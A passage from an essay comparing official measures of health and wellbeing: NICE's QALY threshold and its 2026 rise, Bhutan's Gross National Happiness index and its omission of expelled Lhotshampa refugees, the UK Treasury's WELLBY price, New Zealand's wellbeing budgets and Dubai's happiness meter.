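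They also allow companies to raise a drug's price when the companies know the NHS will pay more. In Naci's sample, the typical cancer drug cost £30,000 per QALY, the top of NICE's normal range, compared with about £6,500 for drugs against infections. The figure is consistent with companies pricing up to the limit, but cancer drugs may also be worse value.

### The trade deal with the United States

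In December 2024 NICE described its limit as fixed until the end of 2028. A year later the government announced a trade deal with the United States that raised the limit to between £25,000 and £35,000. In return, British medicines can enter the United States without tariffs for at least three years. The government also promised to increase spending on new medicines from 0.3% to 0.6% of national income over ten years. OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold* discusses whether this extra spending will crowd out other NHS care.

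Until then, only NICE's board could change the limit, and it had to justify any change by the effects on health and social care. Ministers therefore gave the health secretary the power to set it by order, and removed NICE's duty to consult the public on changes that follow from such an order. Of 203 people and organisations who answered the government's consultation, 76% opposed dropping that duty, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026). Many worried about political interference. Most businesses that responded wanted ministers to have wider powers, and some respondents suggested including power over the discount rate.

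Merron (2026), in *Prescription Drugs*, told Parliament that the regulations would take effect on 24 March. NICE began using the new limit in April.

The department argues that an elected government should decide how much public money goes to medicines. That is reasonable, since the choice affects taxes, jobs and every other part of the NHS. But committees also use the limit to judge when a drug does more harm than good, and a tariff agreement doesn't help them judge that. Francis Ruiz, a health policy adviser quoted in LSHTM's *Should the NHS pay more for treatments* (2025), thinks using the limit for economic policy "muddies NICE's role".

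The drug industry's case for a rise rests mainly on inflation. The ABPI's *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* calculates that £30,000 in 1999 was worth £15,847 in real terms by 2025. But NICE had no explicit limit in 1999, and inflation is a poor guide to the care that new drugs displace. Claxton and colleagues found that NHS spending rose by 6% between 2007 and 2008 while the estimated cost of a QALY fell by 5%, though they warned against reading much into one year.

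NICE (2025) expects the higher limit to let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year, on top of about 70. The effect on prices could matter more. A drug that adds one QALY and that NICE would have recommended under the old limit can now cost £5,000 more, and the patients who take it gain nothing from the increase. If the NHS gains one QALY for every £15,000 it spends on other care, other patients lose a third of a year of healthy life for each extra £5,000 spent on the drug.

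The government had published no estimate of the deal's cost to the NHS by 19 December 2025, according to the Nuffield Trust. Bangor University (2026) puts the cost at about £3 billion and cites research from York indicating that the same sum could produce 618,000 QALYs if the government spent it on preventing illness.

Cross, Claxton and Hill argue in the BMJ that the deal will cause 229,000 extra deaths by 2036. A critique, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, objects that the estimate relies on the disputed cost of a QALY and counts the deal's costs without its benefits. It adds that the same method would predict a similar number of deaths from almost any large NHS spending commitment. This last objection is weaker than it sounds, because any large commitment from a fixed budget takes money from other care. Leaving out the benefits is a more serious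 fault. The old arrangement may also be the wrong comparison, because the government would have had to deal with American tariffs if it had refused the deal.

There is little evidence yet on how committees have used the higher limit. Bean, Monteil and Hewitt, in *How have NICE committees applied the new cost effectiveness thresholds*, compared 12 recommendations made since April 2026 with 13 from a year earlier. Four of the 12 were at or above the upper end of the range, as were two of the 13. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. But the middle of the range has risen from £25,000 to £30,000, so committees can behave exactly as before and still approve higher prices.

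In November the ABPI estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). It did not have to name anyone who would lose. The breast cancer drug Enhertu, which NICE had rejected in 2024, won approval in September 2026 (Dowdall, 2026, *Breast cancer drug Enhertu recommended for NHS use*). The health secretary, Yvette Cooper, called it "life-changing". The higher limit may have helped, but a lower price or better evidence could also explain the change.

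### Why the limit has lasted

Zamora and Towse report that over 40% of submissions to NICE have involved costs above £30,000 per QALY, yet it recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates. Discounts and exceptions explain much of the difference. The limit therefore works largely as a bargaining tool, which is easier for the public to accept than a list of forbidden treatments, and it has survived partly because NICE makes exceptions.

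NICE's narrow remit helps too. It judges one new treatment at a time, and a refusal seldom takes away care patients already have. Oregon ranked almost everything its programme might cover, so critics could see every absurd result.

Committees can also overrule a strange result before it harms anyone. Oregon's commissioners did this too, but they had to rearrange a whole list by hand, while a NICE committee explains each decision separately. Companies, patient groups and professional bodies can appeal to a panel if they think NICE has acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or reached an unreasonable conclusion. Patients who lose care elsewhere can't appeal this way, since they don't know that a drug appraisal affected them.

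The health secretary can now set the limit but can't tell NICE what to recommend about a particular drug, and NICE still requires committees to consider the care that a new treatment displaces. But in July 2026 the government also agreed goals for how NICE should support economic growth (Department of Health and Social Care, *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) economic growth goals*, 2026). Adding such aims will make it harder to tell whether NICE is improving health.

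NICE publishes its methods and the reasoning behind its decisions, so Naci and colleagues could check its record over two decades. But it has increasingly blacked out figures that companies consider confidential, and it refused a freedom of information request from the researchers for some of the missing QALY estimates. The researchers warn that nobody will be able to repeat their study for later years unless this changes.

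## Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index is much better known than NICE's price limit, but far fewer decisions have depended on it. Bhutan is a Himalayan kingdom of fewer than 800,000 people. Its government sums up their wellbeing in a single number between 0 and 1, and for some years it made ministries score new policies for their likely effect on happiness. The number comes from interviews with people living in Bhutan, so it excludes the tens of thousands of Nepali speakers the country drove out around 1990.

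### From a king's remark to a commission

In the 1970s Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the fourth king, said that Gross National Happiness mattered more than gross domestic product. Centre for Public Impact's *Gross National Happiness & policy screening tool in Bhutan* dates the remark to 1972, the year he became king. Gross National Happiness had no numerical measure for the next three decades.

Bhutan's 2008 constitution, which made the country a parliamentary democracy, required the state to promote the conditions for pursuing Gross National Happiness. The government also renamed its Planning Commission the Gross National Happiness Commission. Researchers had already begun trying to measure happiness. The Centre for Bhutan and GNH Studies' *GNH Indicators for GNH Index & GNH of Business Assessment* lists a pilot survey in 2006–07, with 474 questions and 350 respondents. National surveys followed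 in 2010, 2015 and 2022, the last with 152 questions and 11,052 respondents.

### How the index works

Life satisfaction, the basis of the British and New Zealand measures, is only one of the index's 33 indicators. Ura, Alkire and colleagues (2023) explain the method in *GNH 2022*. They adapted it from a way of measuring poverty.

Each indicator has a cut-off that a person either passes or fails. For example, people pass on schooling if they have completed six years, and on safety if they haven't been a victim of crime in the past year. The indicators belong to nine domains, such as health, education and culture. Each domain counts for a ninth of a person's score, but the indicators within it can have different weights. Anyone who scores at least 66% counts as happy. The researchers then calculate:

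index = share who are happy + (share who are not yet happy × their average score)

Take an invented farmer, Sonam, who never went to school.

| Domain | What Sonam fails | Share of domain passed |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological wellbeing | Negative emotions (she often worries) | 0.83 |
| Health | Healthy days (she was ill for a week last month) | 0.70 |
| Time use | Work (she works 11 hours a day) | 0.50 |
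| Education | Literacy, schooling, knowledge | 0.20 |
| Culture | Traditional etiquette | 0.80 |
| Good governance | Government performance | 0.90 |
| Community | Donations of time and money | 0.70 |
| Ecology | Wildlife damage (boars eat her crops) | 0.60 |
| Living standards | Income | 0.67 |
| Total | | 5.90 out of 9 |

Her score is 5.9 ÷ 9, or 65.6%, so she just misses the line and counts as "not yet happy". The etiquette indicator covers Driglam Namzha, Bhutan's official code of dress and conduct. People pass only if they think the code is important and say observance of it is getting stronger. If Sonam met both conditions, her score would rise to 67.8% and she would count as happy, even if nothing else in her life had changed.

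The index counts a happy person as 1, whatever their score, and everyone else as their own score, so Sonam's change of opinion about etiquette would raise her contribution from 0.656 to 1.

In a foreword to the 2022 report, the economist James Foster, who helped develop the underlying method, defends the happiness line by arguing that people flourish in different ways and don't need to pass every indicator. A monk, for example, may be content with few possessions. This is a good reason not to demand a perfect score, but it doesn't explain why someone at 66% should count the same as someone at 100%, or why a person's opinion of other people's manners should be part of their own happiness.

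### The results for 2022

In 2022, 48.1% of people counted as happy, and the other 51.9% had an average score of 57.9%. The index was therefore:

0.481 + (0.519 × 0.579) = 0.781

It had risen from 0.743 in 2010 and 0.756 in 2015. Ura and colleagues also give results for parts of the population.

| Group | Index | Share who are happy |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.814 | 55.3% |
| Women | 0.762 | 43.8% |
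| Towns | 0.796 | 50.5% |
| Countryside | 0.771 | 46.4% |
| Monks and nuns | 0.847 | 61.1% |
| People looking for work | 0.840 | 59.9% |
| Workers outside agriculture | 0.802 | 51.9% |
| Farmers, herders, foresters and fishers | 0.748 | 41.6% |
| People with a long-term illness or disability | 0.575 | 14.0% |

The researchers designed the sample to represent districts, towns and the countryside, so the figures for sex and occupation are only indicative. Roughly 45 of those interviewed, about 0.4%, were monks or nuns. People looking for work scored surprisingly high. The report suggests that their families support them, but they may also score well because anyone who works no more than eight hours a day passes the work indicator, which is worth 5.6 points out of 100. The index has no indicator for having a job.

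Asia News Network (2023) reported that 93.6% of Bhutanese felt happy, but that figure is the share who scored at least 50%. It includes 45.5% of the population whom the report calls "narrowly happy" but places below the happiness line. Counting this group as happy nearly doubles the share of happy people without falsifying any data.

### Scoring new policies

The index describes the population, so officials needed another tool to judge proposals. In 2008 the Centre for Bhutan Studies developed a screening tool, which assessors used to rate a policy's likely effect on matters such as stress, equity and corruption. The Gross National Happiness Commission set out a four-point scale, on which 1 meant harm, 2 an unknown effect, 3 no appreciable effect and 4 an improvement. With 26 indicators, a policy that changed nothing would score 78 out of 104, and a policy had to score more than that to pass.

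Suppose a mining policy would improve eight indicators, worsen four and leave 14 alone:

(8 × 4) + (4 × 1) + (14 × 3) = 78

The policy fails because each harm subtracts two points and each improvement adds only one. This caution is sensible when harms are hard to reverse. But the scale does not account for the size of an effect, so poisoning a river counts no more than slightly increasing office workers' stress.

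The ministry that proposed a policy and the commission each scored it separately, according to the Gross National Happiness Commission's *Protocol for Policy Formulation*. A renewable energy policy passed with 86.46 points from its ministry and 83.40 from the commission. Both gave it low marks for its effects in areas including equity, corruption and stress, and the commission noted that these needed improvement. Karma Tshiteem, the commission's secretary, admitted in *Bhutan*, an interview by Batra, that the scores could be subjective. He said the scoring was meant to enrich the debate by making officials consider effects they would otherwise ignore.

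The best-known test was Bhutan's bid to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which began in 1999. The Centre for Bhutan Studies' *GNH Screening Tool* includes a score for membership that it calls "hypothetical" and attributes to just four evaluators. The historian Mark Mancall also used WTO entry as a test case, because he thought discussing how to apply Gross National Happiness only in the abstract showed "a lack of seriousness".

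The idea of happiness influenced the debate. The Diplomat's *Bhutan’s Long Journey Into the World Trade Organization* (2024) reports that the bid to join the WTO lost momentum as officials clashed over it, and prominent opponents feared WTO rules would conflict with the happiness index. But there is no good evidence that the score itself decided anything, and the delay was not permanent. Business Bhutan's *Bhutan Revives WTO Push as 17 Key Accession Documents Near Submission* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the government had completed 17 key documents for its application, which awaited Cabinet approval.

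The index also had some influence on planning. Officials built its indicators into the national goals of the twelfth five-year plan and had begun to use the index in the formula for distributing money. But Ura and colleagues examined 105 commitments that nine ministries made for 2021–22 and judged most of them unlikely to improve the indicators. They judged only two likely to increase spirituality. These were the researchers' own judgements, but they had little reason to understate the influence of an index they helped create.

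The government dissolved the commission in 2022. Prime Minister Lotay Tshering said other agencies needed bigger responsibilities, and told the newspaper The Bhutanese that the reform had removed commissions with no basis in law. The national broadcaster, BBS, reported that the commission's divisions would go to the Cabinet and the finance ministry. Gross National Happiness remained an official aim, but the concept note for the next five-year plan put economic recovery first, with the goal of making Bhutan a high-income country within ten years.

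### The expulsion of the Lhotshampa

Nepali-speaking farmers began settling in Bhutan's southern foothills in the nineteenth century, and many became citizens after a 1958 law. They are known as Lhotshampa, or southerners. By the 1980s Bhutan's Buddhist rulers feared losing control to them. Nearby Sikkim, a Buddhist kingdom with a Nepali-speaking majority, had become part of India in 1975.

A 1985 law tightened citizenship rules. In a census that began in 1988, officials in the south demanded proof of residence in 1958, such as a tax receipt from that year. They classed many people who lacked this proof as illegal immigrants, including some who held citizenship cards. In 1989 the king ordered everyone to follow Driglam Namzha in public, which meant wearing northern dress, and schools stopped teaching Nepali.

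Large protests followed in 1990. The authorities arrested many protesters, and former prisoners described torture. Over the next few years, officials and soldiers pressed families to leave, often after making them sign statements that they were emigrating willingly.

Estimates of how many people left range from about 80,000 to more than 100,000, partly because some include children born later in the refugee camps, or people who stayed in India instead of going on to Nepal. Bhutan's population at the time is also disputed. If it was about 600,000, the country lost between 13% and 17% of its people.

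The government says that many of them were illegal immigrants, and that others sold their land and left by choice or under pressure from violent militants. Some migrants had arrived recently, and some opponents of the government did use violence. But the government's account fits poorly with a classification of 12,183 people in one camp that officials from Bhutan and Nepal published in 2003. The officials accepted only 293 as citizens whom Bhutan had forcibly evicted, but they also listed 8,595 as Bhutanese who had emigrated and 347 as Bhutanese who had committed crimes. Even by this count, about three-quarters of the people in the camp were from Bhutan. The claim that most had emigrated willingly relied heavily on the forms, which are weak evidence if people signed them under threat.

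Every survey has measured Bhutan's population without the Lhotshampa refugees, who were expelled more than a decade before the first pilot survey. The index therefore did not cause the expulsions.

### Who is missing from the survey

The researchers chose households from lists based on the 2017 census and interviewed one person aged 15 or over in each. The index therefore does not count the gains and losses of refugees abroad.

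Like income per head, the index can rise just because badly-off people leave. In a country of 100 people where 48 are happy and the other 52 have an average score of 57.9%, the index would be 0.781, the same as Bhutan's. If ten people from the second group left, the index would rise to 0.804, although nobody who stayed would be better off. This increase is almost as large as Bhutan's gain between 2015 and 2022.

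Recent emigration may have had the opposite effect and lowered the index. In 2024 the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that 9% of Bhutan's population, mostly young people, had moved abroad. Many went to Australia to study or work. People under 40 score above average on the index. Unlike the refugees, these emigrants left by choice and can return, but in both cases the index can't show whether leaving made people better or worse off. Ura and colleagues suggest adding an employment indicator because of the emigration to Australia. Youth unemployment rose from 19.8% in 2017 to 28.6% in 2022.

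Some people who still live in Bhutan are also hard to find in the results. A household survey can include Nepali speakers who lack citizenship papers, but the 2022 report doesn't break down results by citizenship, so readers can't tell how many it reached or how they scored. The survey misses prisoners who aren't on a household list. Sha Bahadur Gurung died in prison in December 2025 after serving 35 years for protesting on behalf of Nepali speakers in 1990, according to Bhutan News Network's *HRW Raises Alarm Over Death of Sha Bahadur Gurung* (2026).

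The report doesn't use ethnicity as a category. It records religion, and 12.2% of those interviewed in 2022 were Hindu, as many Lhotshampa are, but its tables of results don't compare religions. District figures are a poor substitute because the southern districts with many Nepali speakers also contain other groups, and the index in those districts ranges from 0.731 in Samtse to 0.851 in Dagana.

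### The refugees in 2025 and 2026

From 2007 the United States and seven other countries resettled more than 100,000 people from the camps in Nepal. In 2025 the United States began deporting some of them to Bhutan, which quickly sent them on to the Indian border. *In danger of statelessness, Bhutanese refugees build power against deportation* (Mishra, 2026) describes how Bhutanese communities in America have organised against further deportations.

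About 6,500 refugees were still in Nepal's camps in June 2026, and their representatives told the UN that they mainly wanted to go home, the Nepali newspaper Kantipur reported. They can't easily get jobs or use banks, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal’s remaining Bhutanese refugees seek legal recognition* (2026). Two rights groups asked the prime ministers of Nepal and Bhutan, who were due at the UN in September, to resume talks on the refugees (Bhutan News Network, *Rights Groups Urge Nepal and Bhutan to Address Refugee Crisis*, 2026). Their return was still unresolved in November.

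Bhutan has released some political prisoners but has not let them stay in the country. The Kathmandu Post's *Banished after release, jailed Bhutanese can’t return* (2026) reports that two men who had spent more than 18 years in Bhutanese jails could not enter Nepal to return to their former refugee camp because they had no release documents.

### A careful measure or a cover for abuse

Critics, including refugees and human rights campaigners, say that Gross National Happiness improves Bhutan's reputation abroad and distracts from the expulsions. The forewords to the 2022 report offer some support for this. In them, the heads of the UN Development Programme and the OECD praise Bhutan as an example to the world, and neither mentions the refugees.

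Researchers who admire the index point to its openness and detail. The 2022 survey reached about one in 53 people aged 15 or over, and 96.6% of those selected took part. The report publishes its weights and cut-offs, so outsiders can challenge them. It also includes unflattering results, such as a rise from 45.8% to 50.8% in the share of people who failed the indicator for negative emotions. This level of detail suggests that the government wanted more than propaganda.

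The report gives two different income cut-offs, and its printed rule for the values indicator would pass people only if they thought something like killing or stealing could be justified. These are probably drafting errors, since 95% of people met the values indicator, but they make the results harder to check.

The low weight on rights matters more. Interviewers ask whether people have freedom of speech, the right to join a political party and protection from discrimination, including on grounds of language. An answer of "maybe" counts as a pass, and together the questions are worth only 1.1 points out of 100, so people who felt they had no rights at all could still count as deeply happy. Between 2015 and 2022, the share of people who said they definitely had freedom of speech fell from 77.7% to 69.1%, while the index rose.

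The index therefore measures the people it covers fairly carefully, but this doesn't address critics' complaints about the people it leaves out and the rights it barely counts. Its quality may even help hide these omissions, because foreign officials can praise the method without asking who is missing.

Adding the 6,500 refugees in the camps to the average would now lower the index by less than 0.01, even if they all scored zero. But if a sixth of the population had scored zero around 1990 and everyone else had averaged 0.781, the index would have been 0.65. Readers would learn more from separate results by ethnicity and citizenship than from a corrected average, and the survey, which already has 152 questions, would need only a few more to collect them.

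## Life satisfaction as an official measure in Britain, New Zealand and Dubai

Since April 2011, Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked a large sample of households, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). They decide for themselves what matters to their satisfaction, whereas Bhutan's researchers decide how much schooling, sleep and etiquette count towards happiness. In 2021 the Treasury gave the answers a monetary value.

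HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values one point of life satisfaction, for one person for one year, at £13,000 in 2019 prices. Economists call this unit a WELLBY (wellbeing-adjusted life year). In a cost-benefit analysis, officials can multiply this value by a policy's expected effect and add the result to the policy's other benefits.

### How the Treasury reached £13,000

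The price is the midpoint of two estimates, which HM Treasury's *Monetisation of life satisfaction effect sizes* (2021) derives. The first starts from the Treasury's value for a QALY, £70,158 in 2019 prices. People in very good health rate their lives at about 8, and the paper assumes that someone at 1 would be indifferent between living and dying. A year of full health is therefore worth seven points:

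£70,158 ÷ (8 − 1) = £10,023 per point

The second estimate uses the effect of income on life satisfaction. An extra pound matters less to a richer person, so economists usually relate life satisfaction to the logarithm of income. The Treasury took its figure for the strength of that relation, 1.96, from a paper by the consultancy Simetrica-Jacobs, as HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* explains. At average earnings of £30,673, this gives:

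£30,673 ÷ 1.96 ≈ £15,600 per point

The Treasury rounded the two results to £10,000 and £16,000 and told officials to test their conclusions across that range.

Both estimates depend on debatable choices. Other researchers put the point of indifference at about 2, which would raise the first estimate to £11,700. The Treasury thought 2 was too high because far more people give answers of 2 or below than kill themselves. That is weak evidence, since people may stay alive for their children's sake or because they expect life to improve.

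The second estimate is even more sensitive. Long-run studies of lottery winners suggest that money raises life satisfaction much less, which would make a point worth about £80,000. The Treasury rejected this as implausible because a point would then be worth more than a year of healthy life. Keeping official values consistent is sensible, but it prevents the new value from being an independent check on the old ones.

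The Treasury gives the example of a trial that raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, which it values at £2,600 per person per year. Suppose the programme has 1,000 participants and costs £4.5 million. Ignoring discounting, whether the benefits exceed the cost depends on the monetary value assigned to each point of life satisfaction.

| Price of a point | Benefits | Net benefit |
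|---|---|---|
| £10,000 (low) | £4.0m | −£0.5m |
| £13,000 (central) | £5.2m | +£0.7m |
| £16,000 (high) | £6.4m | +£1.9m |
| £80,000 (rejected) | £32.0m | +£27.5m |

The price is the same for rich and poor people, which avoids the bias towards the rich in willingness to pay. It is also the same for a rise from 2 to 3 as for a rise from 8 to 9. HM Treasury concedes that this gives no extra weight to people with low wellbeing, and says such a weight would be hard to apply.

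Officials also need to know that the policy caused the 0.2 points. People who join a walking group may already have been happier or healthier. HM Treasury therefore has most confidence in randomised trials and natural experiments, and almost none in very small trials of trivial schemes. One of its better examples compares Anglian Water customers who had been flooded with others who had not. The table compares the resulting values with those from surveys that asked people what they would pay to reduce the risk of a flood.

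| Damage per property | From life satisfaction | From willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Water inside the home | £42,172 | £32,869 |
| Sewage inside the home | £145,220 | £101,500 |
| Sewage outside the home | £16,375 | £7,200 |

The life-satisfaction values are higher in every row. The Treasury suggests this may be because they are based on real floods, while the surveys described hypothetical ones. If so, people who have never had sewage in their kitchen underestimate how bad it is, which is a good argument for the new method. But the study couldn't rule out other differences between the two groups of customers.

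### How much British officials have used the price

OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* describes the method as "widely applied" across the British government, but Carnegie UK's *Wellbeing Cost Benefit Analysis* (2026) finds that use is uneven between departments and still experimental in many areas. Before the Treasury set a price, What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* had called the use of wellbeing evidence in appraisal "experimental and immature". Nobody seems to have published a count of the decisions that used the price.

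The OECD's examples fit Carnegie UK's account better than the OECD's own. In one, a 2022 strategy document estimated that raising life satisfaction in the lowest quarter of places to the national average would be worth £57 billion to £92 billion. That estimate puts a value on the goal but doesn't help a minister choose between two ways of achieving it. Another is research on the value of culture and heritage. The Scottish Government has used the price in an evaluation of child poverty projects, to value the gain in life satisfaction when someone finds work, beyond the gain from higher pay. None of these examples shows officials approving or rejecting a project because of the price.

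Life satisfaction is more useful to some departments than to others. The health department already has quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), while the culture department is keen to use life satisfaction because it struggles to value museums and historic buildings in other ways, according to LSE's *Placing wellbeing at the centre of government decision-making* (2024). Officials who subsidise business research find it hard to say how a grant will eventually affect anyone's life satisfaction.

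The Treasury kept the WELLBY's monetary value when it rewrote its appraisal manual. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* explains the WELLBY and refers officials to the 2021 guidance for its value. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she would update that guidance. She offered a meeting with a minister but made no commitment, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

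The 2026 manual defines social value as the value to UK residents, so the usual calculation leaves out gains and losses to people abroad. The main household survey also misses most people in prisons, care homes and hostels, and children don't answer its life satisfaction question. Analysts can still estimate a policy's value to these groups, but they have to find separate evidence of its effects.

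### Layard's case for a single ratio

Richard Layard, an economist at the London School of Economics (LSE), wants the government to go much further and spend public money wherever it produces the most wellbeing per pound. *Value for money*, a 2024 report he co-wrote with Frayman, Krekel and others, calls the ratio of benefits to government cost "the key single number" for spending decisions.

The case for using life satisfaction as an official measure begins with the claim that governments exist to improve people's lives, and that people are the best judges of how their own lives are going. Officials can learn little about loneliness or depression from prices, because people cannot simply buy an end to either, but a life-satisfaction survey can detect both. *Cost-effectiveness and policy choice*, a textbook chapter, presents the method as an extension of NICE's approach beyond health, so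 that officials could in principle compare a hospital with a police force.

Acting on the results would redirect a lot of public money. LSE's *Public spending must be justified by its wellbeing-to-cost ratio* (2024) reports benefits of 14 times the cost to government for apprenticeships and over 10 times for extra police officers. The average road scheme returns three times its cost, and the Lower Thames Crossing, a planned road tunnel, returns only 1.5 times. The top priority is psychological therapy, which the researchers think would cost the government nothing overall because enough patients would return to work and pay tax.

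If these ratios are even roughly right, moving £100 million from average roads to apprenticeships would raise the benefits from £300 million to £1.4 billion. But the ratios apply to policies at a certain scale, and additional apprentices might gain less than earlier ones or fail to find employers. Layard's ratios are more useful for choosing which budgets to expand first than for predicting the effects of a large shift.

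The Treasury has accepted Layard's unit but not this use of it. Under its 2026 manual, officials should not compare proposals with different objectives by their benefit-cost ratios, or reject a proposal merely because its ratio is low. The Treasury has also confirmed that it doesn't allocate funding by ranking unrelated projects this way. Layard said in 2024 that "the need now is to have the Green Book applied", but the current Green Book rules out the ranking he wants.

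### What a weighted total still misses

Paul Dolan, another LSE researcher, proposed giving extra weight to the wellbeing of badly-off people when judging responses to the Covid pandemic. Thoma (2021), in *Weighing the Costs and Benefits of Public Policy*, doubts that any such weight is enough. The weight adjusts for the distribution of wellbeing, but many egalitarians care about the distribution of other things, such as money, opportunities or freedom. A lockdown that closes universities takes an opportunity away from students, including those who would never have missed it and whose wellbeing scores may not change.

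Risk causes a further problem. The philosopher Thoma imagines two policies for a country of ten million people. Under either one, some people could lose 30 WELLBYs.

| | People at risk | Risk to each | Expected victims | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared risk | 10 million | 0.002% | 200 | 6,000 WELLBYs |
| Concentrated risk | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 3,000 WELLBYs |

A simple total favours the concentrated risk because it harms half as many people. Weighting the final outcomes doesn't change this, since the victims end up equally badly off under either policy. Yet many people would think it unfair to put so much of the danger on a thousand people. An analyst can account for this concern by applying the weights to each person's expected loss, before anyone knows who the victims will be. If the weights are strong enough, the shared risk then ranks higher. Both methods use the same wellbeing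 data, so a minister who sees only the total may not realise that the analyst has made a moral choice.

Thoma's broader complaint is that to produce a total, someone has to decide what wellbeing is, whether anything else matters, whose wellbeing counts and how to weigh it. Reasonable people disagree about all of these questions, and elected politicians find it hard to challenge a recommendation that presents the answers as social science. She would give the public several measures and let politicians defend their choice among them.

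Part of Thoma's criticism is aimed at Dolan's version, which counts how good people's experiences are. It applies less to the Treasury's, because people rating their lives as a whole can consider freedom or achievement as well as pleasure. Her point about distribution applies more strongly to the Treasury, which uses no distributional weights for life satisfaction. Layard's supporters can fairly answer that ministers have to make trade-offs anyway, and that presenting several measures lets them do so without explaining their choices. But a total can be published as one of those measures, and Thoma's argument is strongest against letting the total alone decide policy.

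### New Zealand's wellbeing budgets

New Zealand chose many measures rather than one. Its Treasury introduced the Living Standards Framework in 2011, under a government led by the centre-right National Party (Waatea News, *Beyond the Bottom Line*). By 2018 the framework had a public dashboard covering 12 areas of life, such as housing, safety and time use (Victoria University of Wellington, *Living Standards Framework dashboard*, 2018). Life satisfaction is part of only one of these areas, subjective wellbeing. The dashboard also covers four kinds of "capital", or resources for future wellbeing.

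In December 2018 the Labour prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, announced that the next budget would look beyond GDP, in a statement quoted in the International Budget Partnership's *New Zealand's "Well-Being Budget"*. The 2019 budget drew on more than 60 of the framework's indicators, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation. It had five priorities: mental health, children, Māori and Pacific peoples, productivity and a changing economy. Ministers chose these with advice from officials and scientists, and no formula combined the indicators into a single score. According to the Wellbeing Economy Alliance, a later budget set aside a sum for wellbeing within a wider financial plan.

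New Zealand's 2019 budget included NZ$1.9 billion for mental health, the most likely example of spending that changed because of the framework. But a government inquiry had called for much wider access to mental health care the year before, so ministers might well have funded it anyway. Some evidence suggests that agencies worked together more during these years, especially on services for Māori, but regional gaps in access to health care persisted. No study has clearly separated the framework's effect on spending from the effects of a new government and then a pandemic.

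In *Delivering Wellbeing*, the New Zealand Initiative, a free-market think tank, complained that the 2019 budget gave little detail on how anyone would evaluate its results. The budget also froze funding for the national statistics agency, whose data would be needed for such evaluations. The objection was fair, because the government had promised to judge itself by outcomes.

There is better evidence about CBAx, a spreadsheet that the New Zealand Treasury introduced in 2015. Its standard dollar values now cover nearly 300 effects, including QALYs and WELLBYs. An agency asking for money enters the number of people affected and the expected change, and the spreadsheet projects costs and benefits for up to 50 years. Carnegie UK reports that the quality of the analysis submitted with budget bids improved, mainly because agencies had to think more systematically and less because of the dollar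 values. The tool's weaknesses include a bias towards the status quo and a tendency to underplay environmental effects.

In *Te Ara Toiora The Wellbeing Approach* (2023), New Zealand's Labour government described the approach as embedded in the public finance system. Labour lost power later that year, and National returned to power at the head of a coalition. The new government stopped presenting wellbeing budgets and built its 2024 budget around fiscal responsibility. The Treasury kept CBAx and still updates its values every year.

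### Dubai's happiness meter

Dubai began installing its happiness meter in 2014. Someone who has just renewed a licence or paid a fine taps a happy, neutral or unhappy face on a screen at the counter. Government websites and apps offer the same choice. The city combines the responses into scores for departments and for Dubai as a whole. Smart Dubai, the agency that ran the meter, reported city scores of around 90% and aimed for 95% by 2021.

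Despite its name, the meter measures satisfaction with a service. A woman who gets her visa in five minutes may press the happy face even if she is unhappy with her life. The ratings are still useful for finding a slow office. Officials said from the start that decision-makers would receive daily reports on where people were most and least satisfied.

It is less clear how much a department's score affected its managers. The nearest evidence comes from the federal government of the United Arab Emirates, whose prime minister is also Dubai's ruler. In 2019 he named the five best and five worst of 600 federal service centres, ordered that the managers of the worst be replaced, and rewarded staff at the best with two months' pay. That ranking came from a separate evaluation, but Dubai's managers had reason to take service scores seriously.

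Clerks could raise their office's score on Dubai's happiness meter without altering the data. Suppose an office serves 1,000 people, of whom 700 leave happy. If everyone taps a face on the screen, the office scores 70%. If clerks point out the screen mainly to cheerful customers, so that 600 happy people and 50 others respond, it scores 92%. There is no good public evidence on whether this happened, because independent audits of the meter are hard to find.

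About nine in ten of Dubai's residents are foreigners, and they can use the happiness meter like anyone else, by tapping a face at a service counter. But employers usually arrange labourers' permits, so construction workers may rarely visit a counter. Rating a government service also gives a worker no way to report that his employer has withheld his wages. The meter doesn't record who tapped, so the city score can't show whether poorer migrants are less happy than citizens.

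### Frey's warning about manipulation

The Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer argued in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007) that governments will distort a happiness figure once it becomes an official goal. A government whose reputation depends on the result has a reason to change the questions, leave out unhappy groups or publish a more flattering indicator. Citizens also gain a reason to lie, since they can claim to be unhappy to punish the government or attract spending.

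Frey and Stutzer's evidence came largely from other statistics, such as the budget deficits that some European governments manipulated to join the euro. China's growth figures are another example. There is little direct evidence that a government has falsified a national life-satisfaction score, but research on surveys shows that a government could easily raise the score without falsifying anything.

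The order of survey questions can change how satisfied people say they are with their lives. Angus Deaton found in *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (2012) that people rated their lives about 0.6 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 10, if interviewers had first asked them about politics. At the British price, 0.6 points for 50 million adults would be worth £390 billion a year. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988) found that students' happiness with life had almost no correlation with how often they went on dates (−0.12) when the general question came first, but a correlation of 0.66 when the dating question came first. Later research found that such effects are usually much smaller. Statisticians can limit them by asking about life satisfaction early and keeping the order fixed, but only if politicians don't change the questionnaire.

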